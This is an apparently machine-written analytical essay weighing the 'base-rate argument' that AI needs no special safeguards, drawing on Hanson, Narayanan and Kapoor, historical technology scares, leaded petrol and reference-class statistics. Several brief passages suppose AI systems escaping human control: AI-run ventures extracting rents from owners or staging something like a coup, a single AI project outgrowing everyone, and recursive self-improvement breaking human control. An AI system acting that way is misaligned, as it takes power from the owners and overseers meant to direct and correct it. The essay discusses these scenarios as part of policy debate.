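# The base-rate argument against special AI safeguards

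## The argument and the people who make it

In its plainest form, the base-rate argument is that governments should treat artificial intelligence like other new technologies. Its proponents reason that most new technologies make something cheaper to do, and that societies have coped with nearly all of them by the ordinary means of courts, competition between firms, liability for damage, and new rules once particular harms appeared. In their view, nobody has shown that AI differs from the others in a way that would make those means fail, so it should get no special safeguards, at least until somebody does.

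California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have statutes for the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would add a federal definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Liu (2026) reports for the Federation of American Scientists that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing such models, the first at the federal level. In his essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy come down to whether people regard AI as a normal technology.

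### The terms

A base rate is how often something happens in a class of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 5 in every 100 newly licensed drivers crash in their first year, an insurer who knows nothing else about a new driver starts from 5%. The past cases that supply the rate, here newly licensed drivers, are called the reference class. The insurer could have picked drivers of sports cars, or drivers in one town, and got a different rate for the same person.

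A cost-reducing innovation is a new product or method that lets people do something with less money, labour or material. The electronic spreadsheet is an example, since changing one figure in a large budget used to mean hours of recalculation by hand. A chatbot that drafts a letter looks like another. In this debate, an ordinary technology is one whose harms stayed tolerable under general law, competition, liability and later rules. Ordinary technologies can have enormous effects, as electricity did. AI would be exceptional if it differed from them in a way that made these controls inadequate, but not merely because it is new.

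Special safeguards are controls aimed at one technology because of what it might do, such as licences, release limits or mandatory tests before use. California's SB 53, a fairly mild example, covers models that take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A general law against fraud is not a special safeguard, because it applies whether the fraudster uses a chatbot or a telephone.

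The side with the burden of proof must supply evidence or lose. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so the defendant is acquitted if neither side proves anything. In the base-rate argument, the burden falls on people who want special safeguards for AI, who must show that AI needs them.

### Four premises and a gap

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

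1. Past technologies mostly proved governable by ordinary means.
2. People should expect AI to resemble those technologies unless someone shows otherwise.
3. Special safeguards are costly, so their advocates must justify them.
4. The evidence so far does not show that AI differs in the relevant way.

Therefore governments should adopt no special safeguards for AI now.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Premise 1 is a claim about history. Its "ordinary means" include meat inspection and aviation rules, because legislators added them as the harms became plain, so accepting the premise doesn't require believing that past technologies became safe without intervention. Premise 2 bases an expectation on that history, and it is only as good as the reference class behind it. Premise 3 combines a factual claim about cost with a rule about who must argue first, and the rule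 does not obviously follow from the claim. Premise 4 can stop being true, so someone who held it in 2023 has to check it again in 2026.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument moves from "rarely dangerous" to "needs no safeguard" without explaining the step. Passengers want lifeboats even though most voyages never use them. The argument also needs a premise comparing the safeguard's expected benefit with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that AI turns out to be exceptional in a harmful way, *L* the loss that a safeguard would avert in that case, and *C* the cost of the safeguard. If expected cost is the test, the safeguard is unjustified only when *pL* < *C*. The history of technology gives at best a rough idea of *p* and leaves *L* open, and *C* differs greatly between a reporting duty and a licensing regime.

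### Hanson and the analogy with firms

The economist Robin Hanson has defended a version of the argument for years, and in 2017 he made it by analogy with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than almost any individual, and in a sense smarter too. Outsiders mostly respond to a firm's behaviour by suing it when it injures them, no longer buying from it, shunning it, or voting for people who will restrain it, rather than by studying its motives or approving its actions one by one. Owners also have their own reasons to keep control, since those who lose control of an expensive system lose their investment and may face liability and retaliation. Hanson saw no reason why these arrangements should stop working once firms run on AI.

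Hanson doesn't claim that control will be perfect. When he returned to the subject in 2023, he used the economic idea of rents, here meaning the gains that leaders extract at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Competition keeps those rents tolerable today. AI systems in charge of ventures might extract more because they would be faster and more competent than their human owners, and culturally more distant from them. Hanson thought people could live with rents two or four times as high, and with an occasional venture suffering something like a coup, as long as each venture stays small relative to the world economy. He makes an exception for a single AI project that suddenly outgrows everyone else, which he considers very unlikely. He would leave most work on control until concrete problems appear.

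Someone can accept the base-rate argument and still expect AI to cause upheaval. Hanson, for example, expects that at some point in the next few centuries AI will probably make the world economy double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now.

The argument is weakest in its analogy between firms and ventures run by AI systems. Much of the control that outsiders have over firms works through the people in them, who can refuse an order, leak a memo or go to prison. A venture run by AI systems has fewer such people. The owner is still liable, so the analogy partly holds, but liability works through the owner's money and is weakest when the damage exceeds what the owner could pay.

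### Electricity, the internet and AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known statement of the wider outlook. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, one that comes to be used across most of the economy. They mean "normal" as a description of AI now, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

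Narayanan and Kapoor make a causal argument. Researchers develop methods, firms turn them into products, and people then slowly change their habits and workplaces to use the products. Electric dynamos were in wide use for nearly 40 years before their effect showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign the whole plant around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and harms come at the end of this process, when people deploy it, which gives regulators, courts and customers many chances to step in. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. They think losing the licence was a large part of why Cruise fell behind.

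They fit awkwardly in the base-rate camp, though, because they deny that AI risk has any useful reference class and refuse to put any probability on catastrophe, high or low. They use history as evidence of a mechanism, slow adoption, rather than as a source of frequencies. That is a safer way to use the past, because anyone can check whether the mechanism still operates. It also has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They leave military AI out of the analysis. They describe what they "view as the median outcome", but safeguards against disaster are meant for outcomes far from the median. Slow adoption also does little to restrain criminals because, as they later conceded, an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. Their case on misuse therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do if societies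 invest in defence.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes a blunter version of the argument. Its *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) traces much of the demand for stringent regulation to the belief that AI is unlike anything before it, and rejects that belief. The essay follows the ideas behind AI from Alan Turing's work on algorithms in the 1930s through the first machine learning of the 1950s, the expert systems of the 1980s and the statistical turn of the 1990s. It attributes the recent leap to internet data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing, not to a fundamental breakthrough. It concludes that deepfakes, rogue users and the mishaps of autonomous systems are real risks, and that people will manage them as they managed earlier ones, by adjusting rules and practices as they go.

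This history is mostly fair, but it makes a weak case about risk. An idea's long history implies little about how dangerous its results will be. Physicists, for example, had studied radioactivity for almost fifty years before the atomic bombs of 1945. ITIF also points out that the benefits of electricity, motor transport and computing far outweighed the harms. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle whether a particular safeguard would have improved the balance. The remark that every complex field still needs human oversight describes AI only as it stood in September 2025.

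### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson admires *AI as Normal Technology* and accepts much of what it says about the economy, but he disagrees with it about the danger. He thinks AI develops abilities that its makers did not foresee, some of them useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that this justifies extraordinary rules, including rules that stop companies from selling a product. Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and defined "extraordinary", which Thompson had left vague.

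On their account, an extraordinary intervention has up to three features. It is precautionary, restricting an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm from it. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a government limits what a developer may release because a criminal might misuse it. And it bypasses normal governance, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order. The more of these features an intervention has, the more extraordinary it is and the stronger the justification it needs. A precautionary rule is also more extraordinary when a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk.

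They rate voluntary pre-release government evaluations of models as low on the scale and call export controls on AI chips modest. They oppose serious nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can obtain a capability. They argue that a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, to enforce such limits. They also argue that the government would gain a few months at most before others caught up, and that its powers would have to grow with each new generation of models. California's statute has the first two marks in a weak form and lacks the third, since a legislature passed it.

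The second mark is the most debatable, because ordinary law often restricts people who have done nothing wrong. Pharmacists may not hand out opioids on request, for example, and banks must check where their customers' money comes from. A rule with this mark may therefore be routine. The case for the mark has to rest mostly on an argument from liberty, that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

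Nobody should read any of this as advice to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, disown that reading outright, and add that AI's social effects have already surprised most observers, with chatbot companions and so-called AI psychosis as their examples. Their preferred policy is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. In practice that means a long list of work:

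- transparency requirements and audits for AI developers, with legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside safety researchers
- mandatory reports of adverse events, and early-warning systems
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials
- bug bounties, which pay people to report security flaws, and AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids

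Several items on their list are rules specifically for AI. They also want sector regulators to act wherever AI enters high-stakes decisions, and they admit that the transition will not be smooth by default.

### A strong version and a moderate one

Two positions share the same four premises. The strong version is the literal conclusion, that there should be no AI-specific rules until someone shows that AI is exceptional. The moderate version allows AI-specific rules but requires more evidence for stricter ones, so a duty to disclose needs modest evidence and a ban on release needs a great deal.

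Hanson comes closest to holding the strong version of the argument, and almost everyone else discussed here holds some form of the moderate one. In a 2025 essay, ITIF objected to "stringent" regulation, which leaves room for lighter regulation. A year later, its Center for Data Innovation accepted exceptional regulation for a relatively small number of models whose capabilities warrant it. The Center objects to where the line is drawn. It cites projections from the research group Epoch AI that a threshold of 10^26 operations will cover some 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, while a small model that inherits its abilities from a large one may fall below it. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, recommends light-touch legislation that addresses core concerns.

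Narayanan's views have since shifted more than the label "normal technology" might suggest. In a September 2026 note, he still sees no imminent intelligence explosion, but he singles out full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, as the point where human control could break down. He calls it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. He quotes OpenAI as saying that no such loop is running today, so a rule against one would be precautionary by his own definition.

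A single AI-specific rule that imposes little burden, and whose benefits clearly outweigh it, is enough to refute the strong version, because premise 3 has almost no force against such a rule. The moderate version easily survives this counterexample, but it is vague. Its three marks rank interventions from mild to severe without fixing how much evidence any given rule requires, so two people who both accept the scale can still disagree about every bill.

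## What the record of past technologies shows

Premise 1 is that ordinary means were mostly enough to govern past technologies. Much of its appeal comes from a long series of alarms that now look foolish.

### Fears that came to little

English textile workers smashed machinery in the 1810s because they feared it would take their livelihoods. John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1964 the US government set up a national commission on automation. Total employment grew anyway over the following decades, but the handloom weavers did lose their trade, as they had feared, and many sank into poverty.

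Other fears concerned health and morals. *Health Scares* recounts that in the 1880s people believed the riding position on a bicycle caused hernias and a curved spine, and that women in particular could develop "cyclemania". In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940.

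In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) begins with Preston and finds nearly the same questions about addiction in later research on comic books, television, video games and social media. She describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Politicians take up the cause and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start from nothing. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

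In Orben's account, people stopped worrying about radio even though evidence had not settled whether the fear was justified. This weakens the support her work gives premise 1, because a fear can fade without anyone having refuted it. Orben also expects harmful new technologies to appear in time, and she wants faster research so that governments can spot and curb them.

Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, draws a stronger conclusion from similar cases. Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, blames much of the alarm over new technologies on threat inflation, meaning rhetoric that exaggerates a danger beyond what the evidence supports. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy groups campaigned against its scanning of messages to choose advertisements. By mid-2012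 about 425 million people used the service, and Thierer counts this as a case of people adapting. Wide use is weak evidence that the critics were wrong, since many people also use harmful products, and Google stopped scanning messages for advertising in 2017. Thierer would let people learn from their own mistakes with hammers, but he accepts that a ban on private ownership of uranium may be right.

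In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson describes the laws that followed such fears. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art", then demanded approval before publication and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown licensed printers and appointed censors. In 1954 American comic-book publishers, under threat of regulation, adopted a code that constrained their art for decades. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology tend to protect established firms and go out of date, and that the general law of negligence, fraud and contract is nearly always enough.

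His chapter on elevators is the most useful, because early elevators were dangerous. Ropes frayed and broke. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York, ordered an assistant to cut the rope, and dropped a few inches before his safety brake caught. Courts dealt with elevator accidents through ordinary negligence law, while legislatures passed many special rules. Some were silly, such as Minnesota's requirement that operators be licensed, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Others required safety clutches and automatic doors, and nothing in the story shows that elevators would have become as safe without them.

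One case in Dickinson's footnotes also counts against his argument. In 1895 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the company. American courts began to abandon that requirement in earnest only after 1916, when a New York court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel. General law did adapt, but people hurt in the meantime had no claim against the maker.

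If people fear nearly every new technology, their fear of AI is only weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Most of the panics in this literature also concerned the effect of entertainment on children, which has little to do with whether a machine can injure people or help someone else do so.

### Leaded petrol

Other historians start from harms that governments missed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on workplace, public health and environmental hazards. The first, published in 2001, assessed whether governments could have acted early enough to prevent harm. In every case it examined, there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action.

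A chapter by Herbert Needleman and David Gee in the European Environment Agency volume covers leaded petrol, a cost-reducing innovation. Petrol engines of the 1920s were prone to knocking, in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and this limited their power. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small dose of a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped the knocking. The compound was very cheap, and the leaded fuel went on sale in 1923.

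Lead was already well known as a poison when five workers died in 1924 after making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a New Jersey refinery. The manufacturer suspended sales. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied the question for some months and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that much wider use might create hazards it had been unable to study, and it asked for more research. Sales resumed, and industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

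By the end of the 1970s, Needleman and others had linked quite low levels of lead in children to lower scores on intelligence tests. American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol that decade, and Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Courts and competition did almost nothing to reduce lead in gasoline in those fifty years. A child who lost a few IQ points didn't know it and could never prove in court whose car was responsible, and a refiner who left out the lead had to find a more expensive way to stop engine knock. The problem was eventually addressed by a rule on that specific additive.

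Yet leaded petrol arguably satisfies premise 1, since regulators did eventually add that rule. Counting it as a success means accepting a lot of harm, but if it counts as a failure, the other products on the list of successes need to be checked against the same standard.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A volume made up of missed warnings can't show how often warnings are right. The editors of the 2001 volume recognized this and invited industry representatives to send in cases where governments had taken unnecessary precautions, but they received no suitable examples. For their chapter in the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves.

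Researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from four works, most of which were by critics of health and environmental regulation.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on reviews by national agencies, and on journal articles where neither had reviewed the question.

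| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence remained uncertain or disputed | 32 | mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 | coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | saccharin |

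The United States required warning labels on saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that is irrelevant to humans. The Food and Drug Administration was also slow to permit food irradiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that did little damage that year. In 1976, after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died, the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and the government halted the programme after vaccinating 40 million people, following reports of a rare neurological disease among them.

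Planting extra corn and mass vaccination were mistaken precautions, but neither restricted a new technology. That leaves two cases out of 88 in which a government held back a product over a danger that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of false positives is misplaced.

The figure of 4 in 88 should be read with caution because more than a third of the cases had no settled answer. Among the cases that Hansen and Tickner judged plainly real or plainly false, one in eight was false. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more serious objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), responding to the first version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that the reviewers had labelled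 many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. He pointed out that a reviewer using such criteria could miss false positives even if there were many.

The published list gives him some support. It classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider the flavouring safe in normal amounts. The standards are also lopsided, because classing a case as a false alarm requires high confidence that no harm exists, which is hard to get for any substance. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

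Critics of regulation picked most of these cases as their best examples of overreaction, so the sample should contain many false alarms. Few proved to be false alarms, which counts strongly against those critics even after a generous allowance for Cox's objection. But the list omits every technology that nobody worried about, and it consists mostly of chemicals, foods, medicines and radiation. It also measures how often complaints of over-regulation were justified, which can't tell us how often new technologies turn out badly, the rate premise 1 depends on.

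### What a count of successes leaves out

Most past technologies did not end in disaster, but many of them became safe under rules written for them.

Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than two thousand people in the first half of the nineteenth century, although owners could be sued for negligence throughout. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which introduced boiler tests, federal inspectors and licences for engineers and pilots. Deaths from explosions then fell. Federal inspectors have worked in American slaughterhouses since 1906, and American law has required licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926. Because aviation achieved its good safety record under special safeguards, that record can't show what would have happened without them.

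Statisticians call this confounding, because two things changed together and the outcome alone does not show which mattered. Premise 1 still holds, because it already allows for such rules, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If past safeguards came after the first deaths, that may be a reason to wait until then to add them to AI, but it is hardly a reason to expect that AI will need none.

Successful rules can also make the original worry look unfounded. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. According to Hansen and Tickner, the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal but in 1978 required producers to use less of them and to add a compound that blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, almost no bacon contained measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Two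 critics later listed the fear of nitrites among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

The record of past technologies also suffers from survivor bias. If a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to list it, so any such list will contain no civilisation-ending disasters, whether the risk in each past case was one in a million or one in ten. A clean record is therefore almost worthless as evidence about that kind of disaster. It does provide some evidence about disasters that kill around ten million people, because those would leave plenty of survivors to record them.

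A milder form of the same bias affects everyday memory. When people think of past technologies, they tend to recall the ones still in use. Few would list the X-ray machines that shoe shops used until the 1950s to check the fit of children's shoes, because regulators and shopkeepers got rid of them.

The last difficulty is that although most technologies just make something cheaper, this doesn't show that they are safe, because they make it cheaper for everyone, including people who use it to do harm. Suppose a swindler gets $1,000 from one in every 10,000 people he writes to, an average of ten cents per letter. If paper and postage cost fifty cents, he loses money. Email lets him send the same message for a tiny fraction of a cent, so the fraud becomes profitable even though the law and his willingness to break it haven't changed.

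A technology that makes an act easier to repeat can also strain the ordinary means on which premise 1 relies. In Dickinson's account of the English press, the Crown turned to licensing partly because punishment after publication no longer worked. By the time officials caught a printer, many copies were already in circulation. The Crown was suppressing dissent, so its failure is no cause for regret, but the same problem of volume can arise with acts that deserve punishment. Police and courts that can handle a hundred fraud cases a year may not be able to handle a hundred thousand.

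### From a clean record to a number

People who still want a figure can estimate one with standard methods. Suppose the list has 100 technologies and no catastrophes. Dividing 0 by 100 gives a rate of zero, which is far too confident, since a hundred safe flights don't prove that aircraft never crash.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better estimate in the eighteenth century, called the rule of succession. If an event occurred in *s* of *n* past cases, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next case as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that is 1/102, or about 1%.

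The rule assumes that every rate *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence. It weights each rate by how well that rate fits the record. A rate of *p* would produce 100 clean cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^100, so high rates get very little weight. The weighted average of all the rates is 1/102.

The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating how high a rate could be without making a clean record surprising. It divides 3 by the number of cases, so 100 clean cases give an upper bound of about 3% at 95% confidence. At a rate of 2.95%, the chance of 100 clean cases in a row is 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is smaller.

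Both figures depend on how the list of technologies is drawn up. Electricity could count as one technology or as fifty. With no catastrophes on record, a list of 20 gives an estimate of 1/22, about 4.5%, and a list of 1,000 gives about 0.1%. The figures also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Counting leaded petrol as one would double the estimate from 100 cases, from 1/102 to 2/102.

The calculations also assume that the cases are independent, like coin tosses. Technologies aren't very independent, because engineers carry designs from one to the next, and the same courts, insurers and inspectors deal with many of them. A hundred successes may therefore partly repeat the same evidence. If the 100 cases carry only as much information as ten independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or about 8%, and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

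Finally, both methods treat the next technology as if it belonged to the same group as past ones. There is no obvious reason why spreadsheets and pesticides should have the same rate of catastrophe, and there is a separate dispute about which past technologies AI should be grouped with. The record also reflects whatever safeguards people applied to those technologies, such as boiler inspections and pilots' licences, so the 1% is at best an estimate for a technology governed in a similar way. How a government should respond to a chance of that size also depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do.

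## Which past technologies AI should be compared with

According to premise 2, people should expect AI to resemble past technologies unless someone shows otherwise. But past technologies include the spreadsheet, dynamite and the plough, and AI can't resemble all three.

### One case, many base rates

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a comparison group in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. A doctor who goes by the figure for Englishmen would advise him to stay home, while one who goes by the figure for tuberculosis patients would advise him to go, even though both figures are correct.

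Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen, if anyone had collected statistics on them. But Smith is also fifty, a smoker and a clerk, and each detail narrows the class in a different way. With enough details, the class contains only Smith, and he has never lived in Madeira, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

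Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main accounts of probability have this reference class problem too, not just the one that defines probability as a frequency. Suppose a probability is just a person's degree of confidence. If any degree of confidence will do, the number gives Smith no guidance. If it has to fit the evidence, someone must still decide whether to count the evidence about Englishmen or the evidence about consumptives. Hájek's solution is to make every probability conditional. Smith has one chance of thriving given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, and there is no further fact about his chance overall, but he still has to decide which of the two to act on.

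Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that people who make many predictions at once, as insurers do, can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem across the whole batch. Those tools can't solve it for an individual case such as AI.

### The outside view

Forecasters reason from reference classes, often with good results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

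In a 1993 article, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called these two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. The team had taken the inside view, working from its own plan and progress. The expert's answer gave the outside view, which ignores the details of a case and starts from the statistics of similar cases. The outside view suits projects like this because many earlier teams had finished or failed, somebody remembered the results, and new teams overrun for much the same reasons.

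Reference-class forecasting does worse when nobody knows which features of the past cases matter. Even with a good reference class, a forecaster can look at the wrong quantity. An investor who believes that share prices move almost at random learns little from the average price of similar firms' shares, but learns more from how much those prices vary. The investor needs some theory of share prices before the comparison is useful, and people disagree about the equivalent theory for AI.

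### Five classes

Cost-reducing innovations are the largest class of technologies AI could be compared with, and they give the base-rate argument much of its plausibility. Someone who puts AI in this class will expect cheaper services, the loss of some trades and very little chance of disaster, perhaps near the 1% that a record of 100 technologies without a disaster would suggest. The class is large because a technology only has to save someone money to belong to it, as instant coffee, shipping containers and leaded petrol all did. But the danger depends on what becomes cheaper to do and who wants to do it, and the class doesn't separate technologies by either.

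General-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity are a better match, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this comparison. People who use it expect AI adoption to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites figures that give this some support. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

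Slow adoption can still be disruptive. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the crowded cities and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They also give a reason to doubt that AI is a single case. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager who uses social media becomes depressed, researchers still argue about the cause, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If so, a single base rate for AI would average over uses that need different treatment.

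The class of general-purpose technologies is also small. In 2005, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24, starting with the domestication of plants.

Thompson's worries about hackers and biological weapons suggest comparing AI with technologies that let small groups cause mass harm. Dynamite is the classic example. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and within two decades Irish republicans were bombing London with it. Computer worms are a later example. In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a brief period when attackers had a complete advantage, and fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

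Someone who uses this class should expect attackers to do well at first and defences to mostly catch up later. Software firms paid for bug reports and improved their patches without anyone having to restrict access to computers, but governments did restrict access to dynamite. Britain required licences for explosives factories and stores from 1875, and in 1883 Parliament passed a tougher law against bombers within a day. Kapoor and Narayanan add that dynamite attacks in the United States helped bring about the FBI's surveillance powers. Special safeguards are therefore the usual outcome in part of this class. The comparison leaves out nearly all of AI's peaceful uses, and the class looks worse than it is because people tend to assemble it from the attacks they remember.

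Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, compare AI with institutions instead. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as successors to markets and bureaucracies. All of these reduce what huge numbers of people know or want to something simple enough to act on, such as a price, a census category or a paragraph of text. This loses information, and somebody usually gains from the loss. When nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades, buyers no longer had to inspect every load. But the owners of the grain stores could mix good grain with bad so that the blend just qualified for a better grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain felt robbed.

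Farrell and Shalizi expect this class of technology to bring fights over who controls the simplification, and blind spots where data are thin. For example, Chinese leaders who judge local officials by reports from a language model should expect those officials to start doctoring the documents it draws on. Farrell thinks this fills a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he observes that they allow for sweeping social consequences but, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what those might be.

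Institutions can cause severe harm. Officials in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops based on the inflated figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Societies constrain bureaucracies with audits, courts of appeal and freedom-of-information laws as well as competition and liability. The comparison with institutions works less well for harms that don't pass through an organisation. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to see language models as early forms of self-motivated agents, so their account doesn't cover an AI system that does damage in pursuit of a goal.

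### Three great accelerations

The remaining class consists of farming, industry and the spread of early humans. Each made the world economy grow far faster than before. Hanson, who comes closest to the strong version of the base-rate argument, draws his forecast of AI's economic effects from this class.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, collected 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. He found that three successive periods of steady exponential growth fit them with an average error of 1.7%. In the model he prefers, the hunters' economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farmers' every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years. (The real figure was nearer 15 years when he wrote, because on this model the change from farming to industry was still under way.)

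Hanson then asks what happens if the next acceleration is as large as the earlier ones. Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 246 (224,000/909), and industry by about 144 (909/6.3). Since 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, another speedup of either size would make the economy double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson measures the new doubling time in days.

His more recent forecast of a doubling every few months is more cautious but still far from ordinary growth. An economy that doubles every three months grows 256-fold in two years, while the present one grows by about 10% in that time. Legislators can spend two years on a contested bill, and a lawsuit over a novel kind of injury can take longer. Premise 1 depends on rules that arrive after harms appear, and no past technology has tested such rules at close to this speed.

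Hanson answers that the change itself should last about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems, and that large parts of the world grew together in earlier accelerations. The second point offers some reassurance that a single AI project would not outgrow everyone else, but less about who would lose. Farmers took over most of the land that foragers had lived on, and figures for total output don't measure such losses.

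Three cases are a very small sample, and Hanson's method has already given wrong dates. His preferred model would have put the next acceleration in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did. He also fitted a smooth curve to the same data, which reaches infinite output in 2004, but he rejected it because it fitted much worse. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* objects that the record contains extremely sparse information about the time between accelerations, but still values it as support for a theory of growth in which population and technology drive each other. The underlying estimates are also poor. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of long-run growth doubts that fancy mathematics gives more insight into such bad data than a verbal debate would.

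So the growth record is a poor guide to timing, but it shows that a person can reason from history, as premise 2 recommends, and still expect something no living person has experienced.

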